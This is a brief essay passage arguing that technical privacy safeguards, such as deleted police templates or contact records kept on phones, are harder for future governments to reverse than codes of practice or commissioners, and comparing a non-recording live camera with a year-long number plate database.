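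Some safeguards are also much harder to undo than others. A future minister could cancel a code of practice or ignore a commissioner, but could not retrieve templates the police had deleted years before or contact records that had never left people's phones. By that standard, a live camera that keeps no record of passers-by is safer than a number plate database that stores records of journeys for a year, even though campaigners most want to ban the camera.
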